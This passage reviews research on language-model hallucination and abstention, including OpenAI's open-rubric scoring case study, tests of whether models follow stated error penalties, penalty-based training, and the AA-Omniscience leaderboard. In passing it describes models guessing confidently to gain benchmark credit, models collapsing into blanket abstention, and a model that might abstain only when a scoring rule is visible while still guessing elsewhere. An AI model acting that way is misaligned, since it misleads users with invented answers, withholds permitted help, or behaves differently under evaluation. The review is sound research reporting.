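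The instructions also now mostly offer credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. At a threshold of 0.75, the new wording gives 75% of the credit for abstaining, where the older wording would deduct 3 points for an error. Kalai and colleagues report that performance seemed similar in a small test of the penalty wording.

They also used an open rubric to repeat the comparison between o4-mini and the smaller GPT-5 model on SimpleQA. With a closed rubric, the GPT-5 model had abstained on 63.2% of the questions and trailed o4-mini on accuracy, with 16.0% right. When they told both models in the question that only correct answers counted, the GPT-5 model abstained on 1.5% and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right compared with 20.2%.

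When both models guessed, their accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points, which suggests that they had roughly the same knowledge, a question the closed-rubric figures left open. The instruction to guess made the GPT-5 model answer about 62 more questions in every 100, and it got about 6 more right. Only about 9% of its additional answers were therefore correct, so abstaining had been the better choice at any of the paper's suggested thresholds above zero.

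### The case study

The paper's main experiment tests whether a developer looking at benchmark scores would want to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues ran it in February 2026 on four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, one of which asks in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers.

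The technique is a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it abstains. The authors chose this method for its simplicity and noted that others may work better or more efficiently.

They first ran the models with a closed rubric, with and without the check. Then they added an open rubric to each question and repeated the test at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a threshold of 0, where abstaining is pointless, they changed the check so that the model chose the better of its two answers.

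These are the average scores per question for penalties of 0 and 1. Each cell shows the score without the check, then the score with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
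| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Grok 4 lost 13 points out of 100. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at both penalties, and the paper reports the same result at penalties of 3 and 9.

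The two closed-rubric columns score the same answers in two ways, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. This makes it possible to work out how the check changed each model's answers, to within a point or two of rounding. These are numbers per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
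| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

For every model, the check removed far more wrong answers than right ones. With GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones, but only the loss of the right ones affects the accuracy score.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rubric. Each would have done better by abstaining on every question. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain nearly enough.

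### How much the case study shows

Kalai and colleagues call this a "stylized experiment", not a controlled comparison of the models. They used default settings and did not try to equalize costs. OpenAI's notes for rerunning the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list the cost of each model's runs. Grok 4 cost $949.52 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $154.40, which suggests that the models did very different amounts of reasoning at their default settings. The notes also list GPT-5.2 where the paper lists GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the GPT-5 results.

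Comparisons within a model are more reliable, because the scores with and without the check come from the same pairs of answers. For three of the four models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Scoring by accuracy can therefore discourage a developer from adopting a method that removes most of a model's errors.

The experiment shows less clearly what the open rubric itself contributes. As the second column of scores shows, a penalty of 1 favoured the check for all four models even when the question didn't mention the penalty. An evaluator could therefore create an incentive to abstain with a hidden penalty. The open rubric's particular advantage is that a model with the check no longer loses accuracy when there is no penalty. But those results came from a different check, which chose the better of two answers and never abstained.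 The gains were also small, 1 or 2 points in 100, and required the model to answer twice and compare its answers.

Stating the rubric did have a large effect on some models, even without the consistency check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Grok 4 gained about as much from this as from the consistency check with a closed rubric. Conversely, an instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, so ordinary accuracy had overstated how far it trailed GPT-5 and Grok 4.

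These experiments don't test adding thresholds to mainstream benchmarks. SimpleQA already separates abstentions from errors, and the experiments didn't include SWE-bench or any of the other nine benchmarks criticized in the paper. They also involved no training. The results show how existing models respond to an instruction and which methods the new scores would favour, but not that developers would adopt those methods or that models would hallucinate less in ordinary use.

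### Would users accept more abstention?

Wei Xing, an academic at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that frequently admitted it didn't know. Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, made a milder version of the point on a podcast quoted by IBM Think, the company's online magazine. She said that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful either, and that developers need evaluations that help them choose a point between the extremes.

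In the case study, the four models abstained on between 30% and 49% of the questions when the consistency check was used. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, so the rate in ordinary conversation would probably be lower, but many users would notice even a much lower rate.

The best reply is that an open rubric doesn't require any particular rate of abstention. A model that follows a stated threshold will guess when the threshold is zero, and a developer can still sell a product that usually answers. This defends the benchmark but doesn't fully settle the commercial question. As the *Nature* paper concedes, users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a developer has to choose a default for them. If users prefer confident answers, a developer whose model scores well at every stated threshold could still set the default close to zero.

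### Which threshold suits real use?

A related objection, acknowledged in the *Nature* paper, is that no single threshold fits every use. The paper's solution is to test models at several stated thresholds. Evaluators can then measure whether a model adjusts to the threshold it is given, without deciding which threshold is right for medicine or homework.

That reply works for measuring a skill, but leaderboards rank models by a single number. Someone has to decide how much weight each threshold gets in that number, which brings back the disagreement that stating the threshold was supposed to avoid. A leaderboard could publish a separate ranking for each threshold, but that would make it harder to read.

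Stating the threshold also makes the test less like ordinary use. A doctor who asks a model about a drug dose doesn't mention a penalty for errors, and a good assistant should recognize the stakes without being told. An open-rubric test doesn't measure that ability. A model could even learn to abstain only when the prompt includes a scoring rule and keep guessing everywhere else, and its benchmark scores wouldn't show this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real conditions. They suggest that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each context could measure how well a model judges the severity of errors, though someone would first have to assess the different harms. Benchmarks could use both kinds of test, since a model that ignores a stated threshold is unlikely to infer an unstated one reliably.

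### Long and partly correct answers

Sorting every reply into correct, wrong or "I don't know" works much better for a question about a date than for a request for a biography. The preprint's formal definition counts a response with one or more falsehoods as an error. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is about 54%, so at a threshold of 0.75 the model should decline to write it. Most readers would rather have the biography, even with one mistake.

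The preprint calls its three categories "a false trichotomy" and says it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. It lists ways to express uncertainty that the categories miss, such as hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking a question. It also mentions errors that a grader can't detect from the text alone. For example, if a user asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be accurate and still wrong for that user.

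Kalai and colleagues reply that three categories are at least better than two. That is a fair defence for benchmarks that already mark each answer right or wrong. For long answers, an evaluator could apply the penalty to each claim, so that a model would score higher by leaving out low-confidence claims. But the evaluator would have to decide what counts as a claim and how much weight to give each one, and the proposal has no rule for either.

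### Is scoring the main cause of hallucination?

The preprint's own theory traces the origin of hallucination to pretraining, before any benchmark comes into play. Its central theorem compares generating text with an apparently easier task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a collection in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to sort them, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem says that

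error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements labelled valid and the total that the training data gives them. Pretraining tends to make this difference small. The middle term is also small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. When both terms are small, a model that can't tell valid statements from errors must also generate errors, at about twice its misclassification rate.

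For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the preprint derives a more specific bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is based on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

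This is compatible with the argument about scoring because the theorem applies to the calibrated models that pretraining produces. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". They argue that scoring helps hallucinations persist through the later stages of training, but they don't measure how much of the remaining problem it causes.

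Some errors may persist under any scoring rule. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a newsletter review from September 2025, discusses a variation on an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. In the original, the father has died in an accident and the surgeon is the mother. In the variation, the mother has died and the surgeon is the father, but models that had seen the original many times answered as if there were still a twist, for example that the surgeon was a second mother. Even a large penalty would not lead a model to abstain when it is confident in a wrong answer like this.

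The case study gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. With a closed rubric, the consistency check failed to remove about a third of the wrong answers from three of the models, and two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave compatible wrong answers twice, or judged that it had. A better method might catch more of them. On short factual questions, then, a model can detect a large share of its errors with a simple check, and a penalty gives developers a reason to use it. The rest need other remedies, such as the tools and verification layers that Soule recommended.

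Developers could also change pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction, co-author Santosh Vempala told IBM Think. But he cautioned that this might make models worse overall, because nobody fully understands why the present method works so well.

### Who would move first?

The Algorithmic Bridge also doubted that competing companies would adopt a scoring method that takes effort to introduce and draws attention to their products' flaws. The case study shows that if xAI alone had added the consistency check to Grok 4, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA would have fallen from 49% to 36%, taking it from level with GPT-5 to just behind Claude Opus 4.5.

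Kalai and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they directed the proposal at influential leaderboards as well as developers. If a leaderboard states its rubric, a cautious model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when they are, so its developer no longer has to choose between caution and a high rank. A developer can also partly protect itself without waiting for leaderboards to change, by telling its model to guess when it runs a test that scores only accuracy. That instruction alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9 points.

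Leaderboards have less to lose than developers because they don't sell models, but they would have to pay for another full run of the benchmark for each additional threshold. The case study cost $2,778.56 for four models on one set of short questions, and long coding tasks would cost far more. A leaderboard that switched to open rubrics would also have to rerun its older models or stop comparing them with new ones.

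## Whether models follow a stated penalty

Stating a penalty in the question helps only if models answer when their confidence is above the threshold the penalty sets and abstain otherwise. Moon calls this threshold compliance and breaks it into three requirements: abstaining must be an option, the model must have a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right, and it must compare that estimate with the threshold.

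An abstention rate can't show whether a model meets all three. A model that abstains on 60% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 may be comparing each answer with the threshold, or it may abstain on 60% of questions regardless of the stated threshold. Asking the same questions at several thresholds is more informative. If a model follows the threshold and its beliefs stay the same, its coverage can't rise as the threshold rises, and it can't decline a question at 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. These checks can expose non-compliance, but passing them doesn't establish compliance, because a model that answers every question also passes both.

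### Offering abstention and raising the threshold

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages of training, from four fully open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The three checkpoints for each model were one saved after supervised fine-tuning, one saved after preference optimization and the released version. The test used 1,000 short factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. The instruction used the *Nature* paper's wording, with credit for abstaining.

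At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored below a model that always abstains. These scores could reflect ignorance as well as bad decisions about when to answer, since the checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the answers right when told never to abstain. To examine the decisions themselves, Moon varied the threshold on 500 of the questions, with and without an extra line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the released models abstained.

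| Model | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5, with the line | Threshold 0.9, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5% | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Mean of all 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, although under the rule models should abstain more as the threshold rises.

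Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. Stating the same rule as point penalties gave 24% abstention, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, with no threshold, gave 55% abstention.

Individual decisions were often inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one, but without the extra line, checkpoints broke this rule on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions. Some of these reversals could be noise, and the experiment can't rule out that stating a threshold changes a model's confidence.

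With the line in place, abstention was already at 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention also rose by at most 3.4 points, so lack of room doesn't explain the whole result. A more serious objection is that a model might follow the rule perfectly but give nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. The OLMo 3 results are largely consistent with this. However, the models had better information than such low estimates imply. Moon used a recalibrated measure of each model's confidence to select 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of the answers to those were right.

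### Supplying the probability

When a model doesn't follow the rule, it is hard to tell whether it ignores the threshold or lacks a good estimate of its chance of being correct. Moon tried to separate the two problems by supplying the estimate. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 70%, a model that follows the rule answers at a threshold of 0.5 and abstains at 0.9. With 40% it abstains at both, and with 95% it answers at both.

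Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the chance of giving the answer in cases where the decision should change, then subtracted the reduction in cases where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually would also score well below 1 (0.22 in an example Moon works out), but 0.037 is low even for such a model.

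This doesn't prove that the models can't compare two numbers. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's responses depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the supplied probability, so for these models the test didn't measure only the comparison. When the prompt left out the question and answer and presented only the gamble, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51.

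Models that did well on the probe also didn't necessarily follow the threshold in practice. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the probe with the question and answer included. When they had to decide about their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

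A developer can avoid the problem by having software compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "True". After recalibrating these probabilities on questions with known answers, Moon released an answer only if its probability exceeded the threshold. The table compares this filter with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. It shows the gain over a model that always abstains, in points per 100 questions, on the scale that gives credit for abstaining.

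| Threshold | Answered with the line | Correct among those | Gain | Answered with the filter | Correct among those | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 2.5 | 46% | 71% | 9.2 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 0.8 | 17% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | −0.5 | 4% | 89% | 0.1 |

The filter guarantees that coverage never rises with the threshold, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. The filter scored clearly better at a threshold of 0.5, probably because it answered more questions and not because it chose them better. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

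These results also depended on recalibrating with questions like those in the test. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the filter released too many answers at 0.75 and scored below a model that always abstains. When the datasets were swapped, it tended to withhold answers and still did well at 0.5. A developer whose users ask different questions from those in the calibration set can't assume that a 75% threshold will give 75% accuracy.

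### What larger models do

Only some of these results carry over to leading models. In OpenAI's case study, four leading models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, but still scored below zero at 0.75 and 0.9. Moon's four released models also scored below zero at those thresholds on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, but none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold in the probe. Not responding to the threshold at all may therefore be more typical of small models.

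In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, from early 2025, Wu, Tam and colleagues tested larger commercial models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on multiple-choice questions. In the strictest of their main settings, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8 and a refusal earned 0, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at about 0.89. On GPQA's science questions, telling the models these scoring rules raised their average score per question only from −3.66 to −3.47, while refusing every question would have scored 0.

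The same models did far better when the problem was only a gamble, with no science question to answer. In one extreme setting, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so there was never a reason to answer. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When Wu, Tam and colleagues replaced each question with a simple choice among four options, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could do the arithmetic but mostly failed to apply it when they also had a question to answer.

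Splitting the task into three calls to the model raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31. The model answered the question in the first call, estimated its confidence in the second, and decided whether to answer in the third. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave −3.43. But when a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, the separate calls lowered the average GPQA score from 0.34 to 0.30, because the models refused questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average.

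In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that how often models abstained barely changed. They also asked the models for their confidence and compared each decision with what the scoring rule implied at that confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' decisions matched the rule between 12% and 62% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

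Wang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the models' estimates of their own uncertainty and their decisions. The evidence for the gap is good, but the estimates were also inaccurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94%, and their calibration errors from 47% to 85%. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards, every model's score improved, but all ten still scored below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining.

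*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) also tested 11 commercial and open models with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although "I don't know" was a listed option. GPQA was a partial exception, as GPT-4o's abstention rate there rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 99%. On one school mathematics problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong answer.

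GPT-4o has also abstained too often. Moon, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that large models abstained more as a stated threshold rose, but not at the points the threshold implied. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. In a separate test on medical questions, it never abstained, even at a threshold of 99%. The questions and prompts differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the questions and prompts can affect abstention more than the threshold does in large models too.

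A more elaborate prompt can help a model choose better which questions to decline. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that combined a request for a confidence figure, a list of payoffs and five principles about honesty and responsibility. In their main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. To judge whether the model had declined the right questions, they then asked for its best guess on each of them.

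| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Questions answered | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 35.5% |
| Threshold on stated confidence, at the same coverage | 56% | 32.3% |

The I-CALM prompt removed 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that would have been right. It also avoided the extreme caution that a simple "I don't know" instruction can cause. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of questions when given that simple instruction. Ranking answers by stated confidence did slightly better than the I-CALM prompt for GPT-5 mini at the same coverage, but Zong and colleagues report that their prompt did better on the other two models they tested.

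The improvement still falls short of compliance. Under the announced payoffs, a model should answer only if its probability p of being right is above 0.7, because p − (1 − p) must exceed the 0.4 points it gets for abstaining. GPT-5 mini got 64.5% of its chosen answers right, earning an average of 0.29 points for each, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Zong and colleagues found that announcing a reward for abstaining had more effect than any other part of the prompt. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward matters more than its size, which would explain why raising the credit for abstaining had so little effect on the 12 checkpoints.

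### How a three-valued reward changes training

Instead of stating a penalty, developers can train a model on it. Gao and colleagues' method, which reinforces responses that score above their group's average, can also use a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong one.

Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, answering correctly three times, answering wrongly four times and abstaining once. With a binary reward, its average is 3/8, or 0.375. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, its average is (3 − 12)/8, or −1.125.

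| Response | Binary reward | Compared with the average | Reward with a penalty of 3 | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.625 | 1 | +2.125 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | +1.125 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.375 | −3 | −1.875 |

The binary reward makes the abstention less likely, but the penalty makes it more likely. On an easier question with six correct responses, one wrong response and one abstention, the average reward with the penalty is +0.375. The abstention is below that average, so training discourages it.

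In general, an abstention scores above average when the correct responses, at 1 point each, earn fewer points than the wrong ones lose. This happens when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below the confidence threshold, L/(1 + L). The model's probability of being right doesn't have to be provided separately, because the success rate of its own attempts supplies it.

The method fails if the model never abstains in the sample, because there is no abstention to reinforce. It also fails if the model always abstains, because every reward is then zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Researchers therefore usually allow abstention explicitly in the training prompt, and some first train the model on supervised examples.

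### Separate models for separate penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, varying little except the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones.

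They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, producing a separate version for each penalty:

| Penalty in training | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by 2.5 percentage points and correct answers by 19. That tradeoff still raises the score when each error loses 10 points, but few developers would accept it in a general assistant.

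At low penalties, the model abstained mainly on problems it was likely to get wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 1 mostly abstained on 154 problems, and the model trained with no penalty got only 34% of those right, against 88.5% overall. The no-penalty model got 75% of the problems right that the model trained with a penalty of 10 mostly abstained on, so the stricter model probably could have solved many of them. Passing these problems on to less strict versions of the model recovered most of the lost answers. A chain that began with the strictest version and ended with the one trained without a penalty got 90.0% right, using an average of 1.6 queries per problem.

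Mohamadi and colleagues chose when to stop training on mathematics by looking at scores on the same problems they report, which weakens those results. They acknowledge that a separate test set would have been cleaner. In the medical experiment, they avoided this problem by training a small model on one set of medical questions and testing it on another with much longer questions. With a penalty of 5, the model answered 5.6% of the new questions and got 85.7% of those right, compared with 52.5% for the version trained without a penalty.

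TruthRL, a related method, uses a fixed three-valued reward, and Mohamadi and colleagues describe it as closest to their penalty of 1. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for stating its confidence accurately. Although they trained it on mathematics, its calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered far more questions correctly. This suggests that training can improve a model's calibration separately from its factual knowledge.

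### When training collapses into abstention

A large penalty can teach a model to abstain on everything, as happened in the logic experiment with a penalty of 20. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% partway through training, then fell back to 10% as the model learned that answering them scored better than abstaining.

Constant abstention is a training failure when the model could have identified enough correct answers to earn a positive score, but it can also be a reasonable response to the penalty. The small medical model abstained on more than 99% of questions after training with a penalty of 10, for which the threshold is 90.9%. Abstaining was reasonable there because none of the medical versions got more than 87% of its answers right.

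*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how a model can get stuck abstaining during training. At the start, the penalties for wrong answers may be so large that the average reward is negative, and abstaining is the quickest way to raise it. As the model answers fewer questions, fewer of its rewards differ from zero, so it gets less information about which questions to start answering again. Developers usually add a term that keeps the trained model close to the original. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that this term can also lose its effect, and that it permits collapse into abstention more readily than a simpler substitute used in some earlier theory.

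### Training one model for many thresholds

The open-rubric proposal requires a single model that adjusts to the threshold stated in each question. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one on mathematics by drawing the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

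A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better than the adjustable one. If a model ignores the number in the prompt, random penalties have the same effect on its average reward as their mean. The model can therefore learn one reasonable level of caution without learning to use the number. Both Mohamadi's team and Moon report that a version of the method from Wu, Liu and colleagues similarly failed to adapt to a threshold given in the prompt.

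*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training Qwen3-14B itself to abstain with training a separate selector. In the first approach, reinforcement learning taught the model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. In the second, the original model always answered. A separately trained copy estimated how likely that answer was to be correct, and software released the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold.

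The researchers tested both approaches at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning hadn't used. At threshold t, a correct answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. This is the usual penalized score multiplied by 1 − t. The table gives averages over the two thresholds, with scores per 100 questions. NQ-Open is a version of NaturalQuestions, which none of the training used.

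| System | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among those | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Original model's own confidence, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |

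Reinforcement learning reduced wrong answers from about 34 to 6 per 100 TriviaQA questions, but it also reduced correct answers from about 45 to 22. The other three versions that Terven and colleagues trained this way scored below zero. Results varied too much between repeated runs to establish which version was best. The selector did better than the recalibrated confidence in all three of its runs.

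Training also didn't make the model noticeably more responsive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 percentage points in the version whose reward used the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points in a control version whose reward always used 0.75. One possible reason, according to Terven and colleagues, is that if every sampled response is an answer, changing the threshold changes all their rewards by the same amount, so comparing each reward with the group's average cancels out the change.

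On NQ-Open, no system did better than abstaining on every question. This may be partly because the grader accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. When Terven and colleagues checked 150 responses, they found 40 correct ones that the automatic grader had marked wrong. They chose the sample for variety, so 40 in 150 isn't an estimate of the overall error rate. Such mistakes matter in training as well as testing, because each one penalizes the model for a correct answer. The selector's advantage on TriviaQA remained after the corrections.

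Moon used supervised fine-tuning to try to teach OLMo 3 when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, based on its recalibrated confidence. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. It scored better than always abstaining at the new thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75.

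Even this improved behaviour was fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made both versions answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, whereas the first version had answered 1% without that line. Fine-tuning hadn't erased the model's knowledge, since its accuracy when told never to abstain didn't fall. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better. After training at only two thresholds, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75, which it hadn't been trained on, though Moon ran that experiment only once.

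### The same model with and without training

Mohamadi and colleagues found that their medical model abstained far more often when they trained it with a larger penalty, but not when they only stated the larger penalty in the prompt. Before penalizing wrong answers in training, they gave the model prompts that stated a penalty of 1 or 5, and it abstained on 6.6% and 5.9% of questions, respectively. They then trained one copy with each penalty in the reward, and the copies abstained on 46% and 93% of questions.

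Earlier runs by Terven and colleagues compared rewards with and without a penalty. On new questions at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80, Qwen3-14B scored 16.7 points per 100 higher on TriviaQA and 30.9 higher on NQ-Open when trained with a penalty than with a binary reward. The penalty-trained model still scored only 3.4 on TriviaQA and −3.7 on NQ-Open, so most of the gain came from avoiding the losses that binary training produced.

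These experiments show that training small models with penalties can make them abstain more selectively. Stating a penalty to an existing model sometimes changes its behaviour, but none of the models described here reliably followed the threshold. The training experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and questions with checkable answers, so they don't show how well the same rewards would work for a leading general assistant.

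A model trained to abstain may also do so only when a question includes a rule. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to answer every question that had no rule. After training, the model abstained on almost every question with a stated threshold of 0.75, but it abstained less often than before training when no rule was given.

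## Which leaderboards penalize wrong answers

Deducting points for errors separates models that guess from models that abstain, even if the penalty doesn't change how models answer. The most prominent leaderboard to do this since the OpenAI preprint is AA-Omniscience, launched on 16 November 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks commercial and open models. In the AA-Omniscience paper, Jackson and colleagues cite the preprint's argument that current evaluations reward guessing and take their formula from the fixed penalty suggested in the SimpleQA paper.

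### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without a search engine or other tools. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then reworded or discarded the ambiguous ones. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several answers were defensible, so the final question asks for a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 could favour models from the same family.

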